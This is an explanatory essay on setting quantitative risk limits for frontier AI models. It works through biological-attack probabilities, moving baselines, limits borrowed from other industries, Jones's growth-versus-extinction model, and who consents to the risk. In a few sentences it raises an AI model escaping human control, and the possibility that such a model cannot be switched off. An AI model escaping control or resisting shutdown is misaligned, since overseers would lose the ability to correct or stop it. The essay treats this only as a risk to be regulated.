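Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a major biological attack. Analysts think that 20 groups a year try to carry out such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly probability without AI is then about 2 in 10,000, so the model may raise each group's chance by at most half. If experts judge that a model scoring 60 per cent on a test of laboratory skills would raise it by half, the company could set its capability threshold at 50 per cent to leave a margin.

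If safeguards stop four out of five groups from using the model, the model could raise the remaining groups' chances by up to 250 per cent before reaching the same limit. The company would therefore need to set both the score that triggers the safeguards and the share of groups they have to stop. If analysts later learn that 40 groups are trying instead of 20, both numbers have to become stricter, even though the model hasn't changed.

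Because every input is uncertain, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require the company only to run more tests or to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. This makes a bad estimate less damaging but gives the company more room to explain away an inconvenient one.

### More dangerous than what?

Criminals attacked computers long before AI could help them. For harms that already happen without AI, it makes sense to limit the marginal risk, which is the increase the AI causes. Koessler and colleagues stress that this increase has to be expressed as an absolute number. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

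The baseline is harder to settle, because a company could compare its new model with a world without AI, with its own previous model or with the models its competitors already sell. Suppose the yearly probability of a major attack is 1 in 10,000, and a limit allows each new model to add up to 0.5 in 10,000 compared with what is already available. After ten releases, the probability could be 6 in 10,000, although every release was within the limit. Researchers who work on impact penalties have the same problem with a baseline that moves at every step, because earlier damage becomes part of it.

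Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. The problem gets worse if companies also count models they expect others to release, because each company could then justify being reckless by predicting that others will be.

A company can answer that holding back a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already easy to get. That may be true of a single release, but a regulator with authority over all the companies can limit the total risk from their releases. It could fix the baseline at a particular date, so that each release used up part of a shared allowance. It would then have to divide the allowance between companies. Risks that exist only because of AI, such as a model escaping human control, would need a limit on the whole risk, not just on the increase since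 the baseline.

The total risk a limit allows also depends on how many dangers the limit covers. US regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and the blast wave). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total almost unchanged. If an AI company applied a limit meant for its total risk separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would triple the risk it allowed itself.

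### Borrowing a level from other industries

Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. This works fairly well for the risk to one person, because many regulators use the same limit of 1 in a million a year. Regulators agree much less on limits for disasters. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

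An AI company that borrowed the British figure would allow itself 100,000 times as much risk as one that borrowed the Swiss figure. Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than one for a country's whole transport system. A borrowed number is therefore meaningless without its unit, such as a tunnel or a flight-hour, and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

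A regulator can also compare a technology with whatever it would replace. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. This kind of comparison could work for everyday harms from AI. If a chatbot's medical advice is dangerously wrong half as often as the advice people would otherwise get, using it for the same questions should reduce harm. But total harm could still rise if the chatbot is so convenient that people ask three times as many questions and act on the answers. There is no older technology to compare with an AI that could escape human control.

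### Weighing the risk against the benefits

If AI offers benefits that no other industry can match, a borrowed limit may be far too strict or too loose. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may therefore need to compare costs and benefits systematically, though few have tried. The exception they found is in shipping, where regulators divided airline revenue, their measure of aviation's benefit, by the number of aviation deaths and applied that ratio to ships.

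Under a hypothetical limit of one death per $2 billion of revenue, an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be allowed 25 deaths a year. The allowance would grow with sales even if customers were no better off. Revenue would also leave out much of the good AI might do, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use for free.

The economist Charles Jones compares benefit and risk more directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction every year. Society decides how many years, T, to use AI before switching it off and keeping the gains. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should choose the T that maximises

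e^(−δT) × (v + gT).

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth rate. Jones sets v, the value of a year of life at today's living standards, at 6 years of consumption. The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is how well off the survivors are. The best choice of T satisfies v + gT = g/δ. With these numbers, 6 + 0.1T = 10, so T is 40 years. By then, consumption is about 55 times as high, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three.

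The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a second doubling adds only half as much well-being as the first, the best choice is to use the AI for about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also makes people live longer, because they are then weighing one risk of dying against another.

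In both versions of the simple model, the best choice includes using AI only if the yearly risk is below g/v, which is 10 per cent divided by 6, or about 1.7 per cent. In the first version, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best choice from 40 years of AI use to none. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction accurately enough to tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

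The model's other assumptions also matter for policy. It assumes that everyone receives the average gain, so nobody bears the risk without getting the benefit. It also assumes that society can switch AI off at any time, which may be impossible in the scenarios that lead to extinction. The formula gives no additional weight to generations who would never be born, and a reader who thinks their loss matters would accept less risk. Jones's cut-offs are most useful for showing which assumptions somebody has to defend before calling a given risk acceptable.

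### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

A factory endangers mainly its workers and neighbours, but a pathogen designed with the help of AI could kill people anywhere in the world. Applied to all 8 billion people, HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on annual individual risk would permit an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Even at 1 in a million, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable, the average would be 8,000. An AI limit therefore has to cap the expected total number of deaths as well as the risk to each person.

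The average also doesn't show how the deaths might happen. A 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everybody gives the same average of 8,000 deaths a year, but such an accident would leave no survivors to learn from it or receive compensation.

The benefits are spread less evenly than the danger. Developers and investors earn money from a release, and users get a service they have chosen. People who don't use AI may still benefit from cheaper goods or new medicines, but they have no say in whether the benefit is worth the risk. Some industries account for unequal exposure. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. An AI developer can't easily do the same because it doesn't know where an attack will happen.

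Koessler and colleagues list consent among the grounds on which a risk can be acceptable, but no company can ask 8 billion people for their consent. A public decision usually takes the place of individual consent, and the public's role in setting the existing AI limits has varied widely. Elected legislators in California and New York passed laws that set a threshold of 50 casualties. Anthropic shared its draft with a small number of congressional offices, and the public saw it only because it leaked. Companies wrote their own safety policies, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable.

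A company that sets its own limit is judging a risk that falls largely on others, and it keeps much of the profit. Independent checks inside the company could help, but Stelling and colleagues found few. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

Companies can fairly argue that they understand their models best and that legislation is slow. That is a good reason for them to supply the estimates and try out limits in the meantime, as Koessler and colleagues encourage them to do, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Regulators have a better claim to that authority, but only on behalf of their own citizens. A limit set in Sacramento or Washington would still expose people in other countries to a risk that their governments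 had no part in approving.
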